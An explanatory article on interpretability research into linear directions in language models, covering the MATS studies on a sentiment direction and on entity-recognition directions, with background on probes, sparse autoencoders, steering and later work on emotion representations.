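# Linear directions for sentiment and for recognising names in language models: two MATS studies and what they show

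## What a direction in a language model is, and how one is tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers for every word of its input. These numbers get their meaning through training rather than by design. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they mean and how the model uses them. Much of the field relies on the hypothesis that a model stores a property of its input, such as whether a film review is favourable, as a direction in the space of those numbers. If this is right, shifting the numbers along that direction should make the rest of the computation proceed as if the review were more favourable, and shifting them the opposite way should have the opposite effect.

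Two studies looked for single directions of this kind and then altered them to see how the output changed. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found one for sentiment. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a basketball player, film, song or city. They used these directions to push a chat model towards refusing a question or inventing an answer.

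Both projects came out of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), an educational research nonprofit that pairs new researchers with mentors. A cohort runs for about 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, and some scholars stay on for another 6 to 12 months. MATS counts over 500 researchers since late 2021. Curt Tigges and Oskar Hollinsworth contributed equally to the sentiment project, when the programme was still called SERI MATS. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, mentored them and suggested the initial brief, and Atticus Geiger gave further guidance on causal analysis. The paper circulated in 2023 and appeared in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks for language. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, also equal contributors, were the MATS fellows on the second project and wrote the paper with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda. *Do I Know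 This Entity?* was an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models in both studies are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer in turn then updates these vectors.

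Both projects assume the description of this process that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. A layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector that a model has computed for a given token at a given layer.

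Most layers have two parts. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, while attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head compares a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at each earlier position to get a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determines where it reads from. The head also computes a "value" vector at each source position, mixes these values using the weights, and adds the result to the receiving position's stream. Because the head computes the pattern and the values separately, an experimenter can freeze the pattern and change only the values. Tigges and colleagues later do this to isolate what a comma contributes.

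After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Most of the experiments below report a logit difference, the gap between two logits. Suppose a prompt describes a horrible film and ends with "This movie is". If "great" gets a logit of 11 and "terrible" gets 14, the difference is −3. An intervention that brings it to +3 makes the model favour "great" as strongly as it had favoured "terrible". Tigges and colleagues average the difference over a group of positive words and a group of negative ones. They often prefer it to accuracy because it registers shifts too small to change which word scores highest.

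### One direction, three interventions

There is no reason to expect the number in each slot of the residual stream to have its own meaning. One could rotate every residual stream vector, rotate all the matrices that read from the stream and write to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically with completely different numbers in each slot. If the stream holds a property in some orderly way, the property is probably spread across many slots, so researchers have to search for it.

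A direction is a vector d of length 1 in the same space as the activations. The projection of an activation x onto d, written x · d, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. This number is the activation's value along that direction. A two-dimensional example is enough to show how the later experiments use d. If x = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2d from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), the part of x perpendicular to d.

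| Intervention | Calculation | New activation | Value along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Ablation | x − 2d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Patching in the value −1 | x − 2d + (−1)d | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |
| Steering with strength 3 | x + 3d | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |

The remainder (0.8, −0.6) is the same in every row, and only the value along d changes. This makes the method useful, because any change in the output can be traced to that one number.

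Ablation deletes the value, here by setting it to zero. But if a real model's activations are usually near 1.5 along some direction, 0 is itself a strong signal, so experimenters often use the average over a dataset instead (mean ablation). They can also ablate a whole activation rather than its value along one direction.

Patching takes the new value from a real input. In ordinary activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on "This movie was great" and on "This movie was terrible", then repeats one run with an activation swapped in from the other. The resulting change in the output is the effect of that activation. Directional patching swaps only the value along d, which makes it a much narrower test. Steering uses no second input; the experimenter adds a chosen multiple of d to the activation.

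These interventions support different conclusions. A drop after ablation suggests that the model relied on the information along d, or on something closely linked to it. A successful patch suggests that changing this one value is enough to change the output, and it uses values the model produces itself. Steering also shows that changing the value along d can change the output, but the experimenter can set the strength far beyond anything in normal text, so the effect is weaker evidence about how the model normally works. All three interventions need a comparison with random directions, since any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes.

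### From word vectors to a hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than transformers. Earlier systems assigned one fixed vector to each word, and researchers noticed that they could do a kind of arithmetic with these vectors. If they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman", the nearest word to the result was "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is therefore roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and can be called a gender direction. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov and colleagues built models designed to preserve such regularities and a larger test set to measure them.

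The analogy test is unreliable. Countries might lie in one region and capitals in another, so that even mismatched pairs like France and London are separated by similar steps. The step from France to Paris would then resemble the step from China to Beijing even if the vectors held no information about which capital belongs to which country. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured the effect of this grouping separately from the effect of correct pairing. They judged the standard test flawed but still found real linguistic regularities in several popular sets of word vectors.

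In a language model the vector for a word changes with its context and from layer to layer, so the claim has to change too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split it into two parts. An activation breaks down into features that one can understand independently of each other, and each feature has a direction. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, the activation is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, and so on for however many features there are. This is the linear representation hypothesis: models encode properties of their input as directions in activation space, and how far an activation extends along a direction gives the strength of the property. (The claim may concern some properties or all of them, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count the "all" version as already false for some models.)

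The hypothesis requires only that the model store its results linearly. Reaching a result, such as deciding that a review is sarcastic, may still take many layers of nonlinear processing. It is reasonable to expect linear storage because layers read the residual stream through linear maps. A neuron in the next layer can detect a property stored along a direction in a single step, while a property stored nonlinearly would take further layers to extract.

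A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small artificial networks use this room. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored all five in a pentagon, with some interference between them. They call this superposition. If large language models do the same, the directions that matter may far outnumber the entries in the vector.

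### What probes had shown before 2023

For most of the preceding decade, the standard way to look for a property inside a model was to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts the property. If the probe is linear, its weights also give a direction for that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice in language processing back to studies of word vectors in 2015. Many later papers trained probes for grammatical categories, sentence structure and aspects of meaning, and the probes often did well. By 2023 there was plenty of evidence that linear classifiers could predict properties from activations, but much less agreement on what that proved.

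A probe may learn a task itself instead of revealing what the language model represents. To test this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, always the same for the same word, and trained the probes to predict those tags. A probe can solve this second task only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the network did nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

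That is a fair argument for linear probes, though 71.2% on random labels is also concerning. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected that the control task hardly resembles language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solution is to memorise each word's tag. The control also works best for properties of single words. Belinkov notes that nobody had a clear way to extend it to properties of whole sentences, and the sentiment of a review is such a property.

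A second worry is that the probe detects something other than the intended concept. If horror films get worse reviews than comedies, a sentiment probe could score well by detecting horror. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrated this effect on synthetic text, using representations that did not contain the concept at all. Probes scored about 50%, which is chance, when the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, but their accuracy rose as the correlation in the data increased. The effect is milder in real models. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), probes predicted the gender and number of nouns almost perfectly from the activations of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Tests with counterfactual sentences then suggested that such scores overstate how well one can predict either property from the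 activations.

Even if a probe passes both checks, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Experimenters train the probe after the model is finished, and the training does not involve the model's own predictions. To find out whether the model uses the information, they have to interfere with the model.

Researchers were doing this long before the MATS projects, and one early case concerned sentiment. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next character. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A simple cut-off on that unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096. When they held the unit at +1 or −1 during text generation,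 the network wrote positive or negative reviews to match. The evidence that the unit controls sentiment is thin, because it consists of sample texts, and Radford and colleagues remark that the negative ones sometimes contain positive sentences. Still, the experiment is recognisably the same as steering, with a single unit in place of a general direction.

Belinkov describes another early intervention, in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural to nudge a language model's activations. The model got better at sentences that test whether the verb agrees with its subject, so in this case the probe had found something the model used.

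Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reached a less favourable conclusion by removing information instead. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe could beat guessing. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

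| Information removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Before any information was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. It clearly depended on part of speech. A probe could also tell where phrases start, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for always giving the most common answer, but deleting that information did not hurt word prediction. When the experimenters hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, the deletion lowered accuracy by slightly less than one percentage point. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal.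 Six properties are too few to conclude much from this, and they suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. Still, the phrase result is enough to show that a good probe score doesn't prove the model uses the information at the place where the probe found it.

As the column of directions shows, it took 264 directions to remove a property with only 12 categories. The claim that one direction carries most of a model's information about sentiment is therefore strong, and it would be surprising if it holds up. Causal tests in general were already in use before 2023.

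### Sparse autoencoders

Another limitation of a probe is that someone must decide in advance what to look for and collect labels for it. The sentiment project uses labels, starting from words with known sentiment. One of its methods, distributed alignment search, trains the direction on the effect of patching along it instead of on how accurately sentiment can be read from it. The project on names starts from a tool that needs no labels.

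A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers use SAEs to deal with superposition, in which a model packs more features into its activations than the activations have dimensions. If each feature is rare, using a few directions at a time from a large set is a sensible way to separate them. Ferrando and colleagues use SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models.

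1. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector, which gives one score for each entry in the dictionary. These entries are called latents.
2. A threshold, learned separately for each latent, sets low scores to zero and passes the others through unchanged. With a threshold of 2, a score of 1.9 becomes 0 and a score of 2.1 stays 2.1. The surviving number is the latent's activation value.
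3. The decoder holds one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation value, adds up the results together with another constant vector, and returns the sum as its reconstruction of x.

In symbols, with a(x) for the list of activation values after the threshold, the reconstruction is a(x)W + b, where each row of W is a decoder direction. Training minimises

‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (number of latents with a value above zero).

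The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. A higher λ means fewer active latents and a less accurate copy. Without the penalty, the network could spread every activation over thousands of latents that mean nothing on their own.

The reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder directions, so steering with a latent's direction d, by adding α times d to the residual stream, amounts to increasing that latent's activation by α. A researcher can search the dictionary for a latent that activates on the relevant inputs, then ablate its direction or steer with it, as with any other direction.

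SAEs have several weaknesses. Their reconstructions lose information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, which made the model's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train the SAE, and often no small set of latents matches the concept a researcher has in mind. Because an SAE can only return sums of directions, finding them is not evidence that the model itself works that way. And with thousands of latents in every layer, a few will separate almost any two groups of inputs by chance. If researchers pick a latent for how well it separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, they need to test it on names they didn't use to pick it, and then in an intervention.

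## Finding a direction for sentiment

To find a direction for sentiment, an experimenter needs texts that differ in sentiment and almost nothing else. Tigges and colleagues generated short film reviews from a template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". A model that detects the sentiment should continue with a matching word. This was the simplest task they could think of that the smallest models could do by next-token prediction, with no extra training.

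### Word lists, datasets and models

The template uses 8 verbs and 85 adjectives, with 55 of the adjectives used to fit the direction and 30 to test it. The first version of *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) includes the full lists. The fitting list has 31 positive and 24 negative adjectives, although the text gives 30 of each. Some of the test words are only faintly emotional, such as "modern" and "crisp", which count as positive, and "ancient" and "noisy", which count as negative.

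The score is the average logit difference between five positive continuations and five negative ones, and all ten words are also in the fitting list. A model can therefore get part of its score by repeating the adjective in the prompt. Testing on new adjectives removes this shortcut from the evaluation, but not from the fitting.

A second template, ToyMoodStory, has two characters. Carl hates parties and avoids them, while Jack loves parties and joins them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether Jack feels "excited" or "nervous", which requires keeping track of who feels what. Tigges and colleagues use this template mainly to study where in a text the model stores sentiment. They also use three collections of real text. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank holds 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase. The IMDB set has 25,000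 longer reviews, and OpenWebText contains ordinary web pages of the kind GPT-2 was trained on. They find the main directions with the film-review template and test them on the real text.

Most of the experiments use GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, but used Pythia-1.4b or GPT2-small where computing time was limited. They also repeated parts of the work on Gemma-2B, Qwen-1.8B and StableLM-3B. These replications matter a good deal because their results look less tidy than those from Pythia.

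### Five ways to fit a direction

All five methods start from the same vectors. For each review x, the vector a(x) is the residual stream at the adjective in one layer. P is the set of positive reviews and N is the set of negative ones. Tigges and colleagues kept the vectors at the verbs for testing.

The mean difference is the simplest method. It averages the vectors for each group and subtracts:

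d = (average of a(x) over P) − (average of a(x) over N).

Anything the two groups share, such as information about being an adjective in a film review, cancels out.

k-means does without the labels. It places two centres, c₀ and c₁, among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. The direction is c₁ − c₀. If the two clusters happen to be the positive and the negative words, this is the mean difference again. Nothing forces that outcome, so when it occurs, sentiment must be one of the most obvious ways to divide these adjectives. Principal component analysis also ignores the labels and takes the direction along which the vectors vary most.

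Logistic regression is a linear probe. It estimates the probability that a review is positive as

1 / (1 + exp(−w · a(x))),

chooses the weights w that best fit the labels, and returns w divided by its length.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the model's output as well. Take a positive review p, a negative review n and some direction θ of length 1. DAS applies directional patching to both reviews, giving each the other's value along θ:

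a(p) → a(p) − (a(p) · θ)θ + (a(n) · θ)θ,

and the reverse for a(n). If θ carries the sentiment, the positive review should now get a negative continuation and the negative review a positive one. DAS measures how far this happens with

M(θ) = Σ over altered positive reviews [logit(negative word) − logit(positive word)] + Σ over altered negative reviews [logit(positive word) − logit(negative word)],

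and adjusts θ in small steps that raise M. (The published formula has each difference the other way round. Maximising that version, as the text instructs, would reward a direction that changes nothing. The glossary of the 2023 version speaks of minimising, which amounts to the formula given here.) DAS can also look for a plane or a larger subspace. It then learns a rotation of the whole space and swaps the first k coordinates of the rotated vectors instead of one.

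Because DAS trains on the effect of patching, it should find directions with large effects, but this training also makes its results somewhat suspect. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit to its small set of training texts, and that it may work by pushing activations into regions they never reach in normal use. Both problems are less likely if the other four methods, which don't use the model's output, find nearly the same direction.

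### How far the methods agree

Tigges and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how closely the directions agree. For two vectors of length 1, this is the projection of one onto the other. It is 100% for identical directions and 0% for directions at right angles. Random directions had a similarity of 5% or less with every fitted direction. The table shows the similarities found in the first layer of five models.

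| Pair of methods | Pythia-2.8b | GPT2-small | Qwen-1.8B | Gemma-2B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS and k-means | 82.4% | 72.6% | 58.5% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| DAS and regression | 86.1% | 87.1% | 80.3% | 51.1% | 68.8% |
| DAS and mean difference | 86.1% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 68.7% |
| k-means and regression | 95.1% | 79.4% | 68.5% | 45.8% | 47.6% |
| Regression and mean difference | 99.9% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 81.4% | 99.9% |

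In Pythia-2.8b, the directions agree strongly for vectors with thousands of entries, though cosine similarities of 82 to 86% still mean they are 31 to 35 degrees apart. In StableLM-3B, the DAS and k-means directions are about 73 degrees apart, much closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

Tigges and colleagues conclude from the similarities in Pythia-2.8b that the methods all return noisy approximations of one direction. One can check this by supposing that each method returns the true direction plus an error of its own, and that the errors are unrelated. In a space this large, unrelated errors are almost at right angles to each other, so the similarity between two methods should be about the product of each one's similarity to the true direction. Three methods give three pairwise similarities, which is enough to solve for each method's similarity to the true direction.

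In the solution, the directions that k-means, regression and principal components find in Pythia-2.8b are 99%, 96% and 81% similar to the true direction, respectively. The direction DAS finds is between 83% and 89% similar to the other three. These results support the claim well for this model.

This doesn't hold in StableLM-3B, where k-means and principal components have a similarity of 79.7%, while their similarities to regression are 47.6% and 78.6% respectively. The same equations give principal components a similarity of 115% to the true direction, which is impossible. K-means and principal components must have something in common that regression lacks. Both ignore the labels and follow whatever varies most among the adjectives, which in StableLM's first layer is probably only partly sentiment. Gemma-2B is puzzling for a different reason. Even regression and the mean difference, which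 match almost perfectly everywhere else, have a similarity of only 81.4% there.

Another reason to be careful with the high numbers is that all five methods learned from the same few dozen words in the same sentence. A near-perfect match between two methods shows that they find the same direction from those words, but both might have found a different one from other words.

Tigges and colleagues tested the k-means clusters on other words. In GPT2-small, clusters fitted to the training adjectives sorted the held-out adjectives with 100% accuracy in layers 0 to 9, where layer 0 is the input to the first layer. They sorted the verbs with 83.3% accuracy at layer 0 and 100% from layer 1 to layer 11. These scores are all multiples of one twelfth, so there were probably only about a dozen test items. The clusters did much worse in a third template, "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination.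 The traveller felt very", where accuracy was 50% (chance) at layer 0 and peaked at 84.2% in layer 6. GPT2-medium stayed at 50% or just below in its first several layers and reached 94.7% in layer 11. The description "generally very strong" is fair for adjectives and verbs, but not for adverbs in most layers. The better results in the middle layers suggest that a more general form of sentiment appears only after some processing. Patching along the direction also transfers best to real reviews in the middle layers.

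### Sentiment in ordinary text

A direction fitted to film reviews might track only praise for films. To see what it responds to in general text, Tigges and colleagues projected token activations from OpenWebText onto it. They divided the range of values into 20 equal intervals, drew 20 tokens from each, and had GPT-4 label each token's sentiment given 20 tokens of surrounding text. Tokens at one end were mostly positive, those at the other end were mostly negative, and those in a wide middle band were mostly neutral.

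For a score, they took the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of values and counted how often the direction agreed with GPT-4.

| Method | GPT2-small, 2023 version | GPT2-small, 2024 version | Gemma-2B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 78% | 86.4% | 92.8% | 77.7% |
| Principal components | 81% | 82.2% | 81.1% | 68.1% |
| Mean difference | 80% | 85.0% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
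| DAS | 86% | 80.8% | 92.9% | 83.6% |

The text of the 2024 paper gives "over 90%" for GPT2-small, but only logistic regression reaches that figure. The other methods score between 80.8% and 86.4%. The paper also prints the same five numbers as the results for Pythia-2.8b. Two models are very unlikely to have the same scores to a tenth of a percentage point on all five methods, so one set is presumably a copying mistake. K-means and DAS also swapped places between the 2023 and 2024 versions. GPT-4 chose among three labels in 2023 and, according to a footnote, among five in 2024, which may explain part of the change. The broad result still holds because every method does far better than chance, but differences of a few percentage points are not a reliable way to rank the methods.

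In Gemma-2B, the directions found by k-means and DAS have a similarity of only 55%, yet both reach about 93% accuracy. Two quite different directions can therefore both pick out emotional words at their extremes. Perhaps sentiment is spread over several directions in that model and each method finds a different part. The test may also be too easy to distinguish a good direction from a mediocre one.

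The test is narrow. It covers about one token in 500, and it shows that tokens with extreme values usually express sentiment, but not how many emotional words get such values. The labels also come only from GPT-4, and in the 2023 version Tigges and colleagues say that people gave them only a cursory check. In a model's first layer, a token's vector still consists largely of what the model has stored about that word, with little from the context. High accuracy there shows that the direction captures words' usual associations. The paper's examples fit this reading, including "joy", "misery", "migraine" and "remission", along with names such as Walt Disney World and Bashar Assad.

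Tigges and colleagues interpret the wide spread of neutral words along the sentiment direction as a sign of superposition. If no other features overlapped with the direction, neutral words should all have close to the same value along it. Under superposition, unrelated features overlap slightly with the direction and shift neutral words both ways along it, which would produce a broad neutral band with emotional words only at the ends. This is plausible, but a slightly wrong direction would also pick up unrelated features and produce much the same band.

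They also projected the opening of *Harry Potter* in French onto the sentiment direction. In the middle layers, the extreme values fell on suitable phrases, such as "gris et triste" (grey and sad). The pattern did not appear in the first couple of layers, probably because the tokenizer cuts French words into awkward pieces. If a direction learned from English adjectives also worked in French, that would be good evidence for an abstract representation of sentiment, but this test covered only a few paragraphs, judged by eye with no score. It is also unclear which model was used, because the appendix names Pythia-2.8b as the smallest model with hints of the effect, while the main figure shows it in Pythia-1.4b.

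### Negation

In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" is negative but the sentence is encouraging. If the direction only records the associations of words, the value along it at "doubt" should stay negative in every layer. Tigges and colleagues tested this in GPT2-small by taking the direction k-means had found in the first layer and measuring the value along it at each later layer. In the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the values at "fail" and "doubt" start out negative and turn positive after a few layers, while the value at "like" goes from positive to negative.

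They then wrote 27 examples of this sort and compared the first layer with the tenth. The sign flipped in 96% of them (26 of 27) with the k-means direction, 96% with DAS and 100% with logistic regression. The 2023 version also gives 89% for the mean difference and 78% for principal components. The median size of the flip was 69% for k-means, 86% for regression and 107% for DAS. These percentages must measure how far past zero the value ended, as a share of its starting size, because a total change of less than 100% could not have changed the sign. A word that starts at −1 on the k-means direction thus typically ends near +0.7.

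Although the sample is small, this is stronger evidence than the labels on single tokens. A direction that represented only word associations would not behave this way. A general drift of the activations from layer to layer can't explain the result either, because "doubt" and "like" move in opposite directions within the same text. Testing the same words in sentences without a negation would be a useful comparison.

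Tigges and colleagues also looked for the parts of GPT2-small that flip sentiment. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Most of these vectors are nearly at right angles to the sentiment direction, but a few are strongly aligned with it, and several of the neurons that add the aligned vectors respond to negation. One neuron in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Another, in layer 5, activates on negative words that follow "didn't" or "doesn't". Tigges and colleagues traced the "hesitate" neuron back to an attention head in layer 1 that attends from "hesitate" to the preceding word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". They call these individual cases anecdotal, but the cases suggest how the flip can happen. An attention head carries information about the "not" to the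 later word, and a neuron responds by adding a vector that shifts the value along the sentiment direction.

A much larger model shows a similar progression. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a user who reports feeling an emotion with one who reports not feeling it. In the early layers, the vector for that emotion was about equally active at the emotion word in both cases. In the late layers, it was still strong when the user reported feeling the emotion, but near zero when the user reported not feeling it. They note the similarity to earlier findings on sentiment.

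The difference between dropping to zero and changing sign makes sense. On an axis from bad to good, "not like" belongs near "dislike", so negation should change the sign. When each emotion has its own vector, negating "happy" should only drop the happiness vector's activation to zero, because someone who isn't happy need not be sad.

### One axis or several

The film reviews are labelled only as positive or negative. "Tragic", "disgusting", "annoying" and "boring" mean different things, but they all carry the label "negative", so any method that uses the labels will search for what they have in common. A single direction's success on this data is therefore weak evidence that sentiment has only one dimension. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they may have found either a universal sentiment direction or just the main component of several directions that models use for different tasks.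 They suspect that the direction would split into more specific features, as researchers had seen features in sparse autoencoders do.

To test whether sentiment takes up more than one dimension, the researchers let DAS fit larger subspaces in GPT2-small, starting with one dimension and doubling the number each time. More dimensions improved the results on the film-review adjectives used for training, but not on a separate template about a character's mood, where an adverb carries the sentiment. In Pythia-1.4b, going from one dimension to three even weakened the effect on sentences from the Stanford treebank. The extra dimensions seem to pick up peculiarities of the training template.

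This supports a single axis for sentiment in the sense of good or bad, but it can't show whether the models represent more than that. DAS keeps a dimension only if swapping it helps turn a positive continuation into a negative one, and the difference between a sad film and a disgusting one doesn't affect that score. DAS would therefore have missed a second dimension that wasn't needed to complete the mood template.

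Another doubt is whether there is one axis with two ends or two separate directions, one for positive and one for negative. Tigges and colleagues answer with some algebra. They report a second direction, x, that separates emotional words of either kind from neutral ones. Let y be the sentiment direction. Then

p = x + y and n = x − y

are a positive and a negative direction, and one can recover the originals as x = (p + n)/2 and y = (p − n)/2. If a text is positive to degree s and negative to degree t, then

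sp + tn = (s + t)x + (s − t)y.

Both sides describe the same point in the same plane. For this reason Tigges and colleagues consider the distinction not well defined.

That is geometrically correct, but it still needs two dimensions. The sentiment axis records only s − t, so a word like "bittersweet", with s = t = 1, gets the value 0 on it, the same as "table", and only x distinguishes them. The choice of description may also matter for whatever reads the activations. The latents of a sparse autoencoder cannot be negative, so it needs two latents to represent an axis, one for each end. Experiments can show whether some of a model's heads read only p and others only n, in which case the two-direction description would be more natural.

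In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) object more broadly that the sentiment study collapses emotion into a single positive-negative axis. They used neutral sentences that had each been rewritten to express several different emotions, so that emotion was the main thing that varied. They averaged the activations in each sentence and computed the principal components, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The first component resembles valence, psychologists' term for how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. (Tigges and colleagues use "valence direction" differently, for x, which separates emotional from neutral words.) The second looks to them like dominance, or a sense of control, the third like the urge to approach or avoid, and the fourth like arousal, meaning how intense or calm an emotion is.

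The order of the emotions along these components is stable across layers, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 for the first component and 0.80 for the third. The components' names are less certain, because they come from looking at where a handful of emotions fall. The second component, for example, has fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other, so it could just as well be called a second version of valence.

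Three studies from April 2026 compared such components with human ratings or with standard models from psychology, and all of them found a prominent axis like the sentiment direction. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. The first principal component of the resulting vectors accounts for 26% of their variance, and the second for 15%. Across the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, the first component correlates with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. The researchers do not find this surprising and expect that much simpler models of word meaning would show something similar. Although the sentiment axis is the largest single component, about three quarters of the variation among emotions lies outside it.

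Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, worked with Reddit comments carrying 27 emotion labels, again in Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the average activation for neutral comments from the average for each emotion. The first principal component of these differences correlates at up to 0.89 with valence, as rated by the model itself, while no single component exceeds 0.54 for arousal. A weighted combination of several components raises the correlations to 0.97 and 0.87, but with only 27 emotions to fit, such combinations can look better than they are. A more telling test used 44,728 single words that people had rated. The valence axis correlated at 0.71 with those ratings, and the arousal axis at only 0.23. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to arousal depending on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply. However, adding the arousal direction during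 text generation made the output more intense with almost no change in how positive it was, so the arousal axis is not just an artefact of the fit.

The studies differ on what comes after valence. Arousal is the second component in Claude, the fourth in Reichman's analysis, and spread over several in Sun and colleagues' analysis. Some of this difference probably comes from the method, because principal components describe the variation within a particular list of emotions. A list with many kinds of anger, for example, will produce an axis that separates them. The first component doesn't seem to depend much on the list.

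Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, studied the shape that emotions form in a model's activations. For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier on the activations and treated its accuracy as a distance, so emotions that are easy to tell apart count as far apart. They then drew maps that preserve these distances as well as possible. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the map is V-shaped, with neutral at the point and the positive and negative emotions along the two arms. It matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

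One would expect the directions p and n to form a V. Its arms point away from neutral, the distance between them corresponds to the sentiment axis y, and the height above the tip corresponds to x. Sun and colleagues found a circle instead, although both groups used the same collection of Reddit comments. The groups measured different things in different models, so it is hard to say which shape is more accurate.

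Choi and Weber also found that the distances don't fit into a few dimensions. By one measure of how widely the variation spreads, Gemma's 20 emotions occupy about 17 dimensions. That number is probably too high. The classifiers in Gemma averaged more than 90% accuracy, so most distances are close to the maximum, and 20 equally distant points always need 19 dimensions. A more informative result is that one axis stood out significantly from the rest in 16 of the 42 layers, and it looked like valence.

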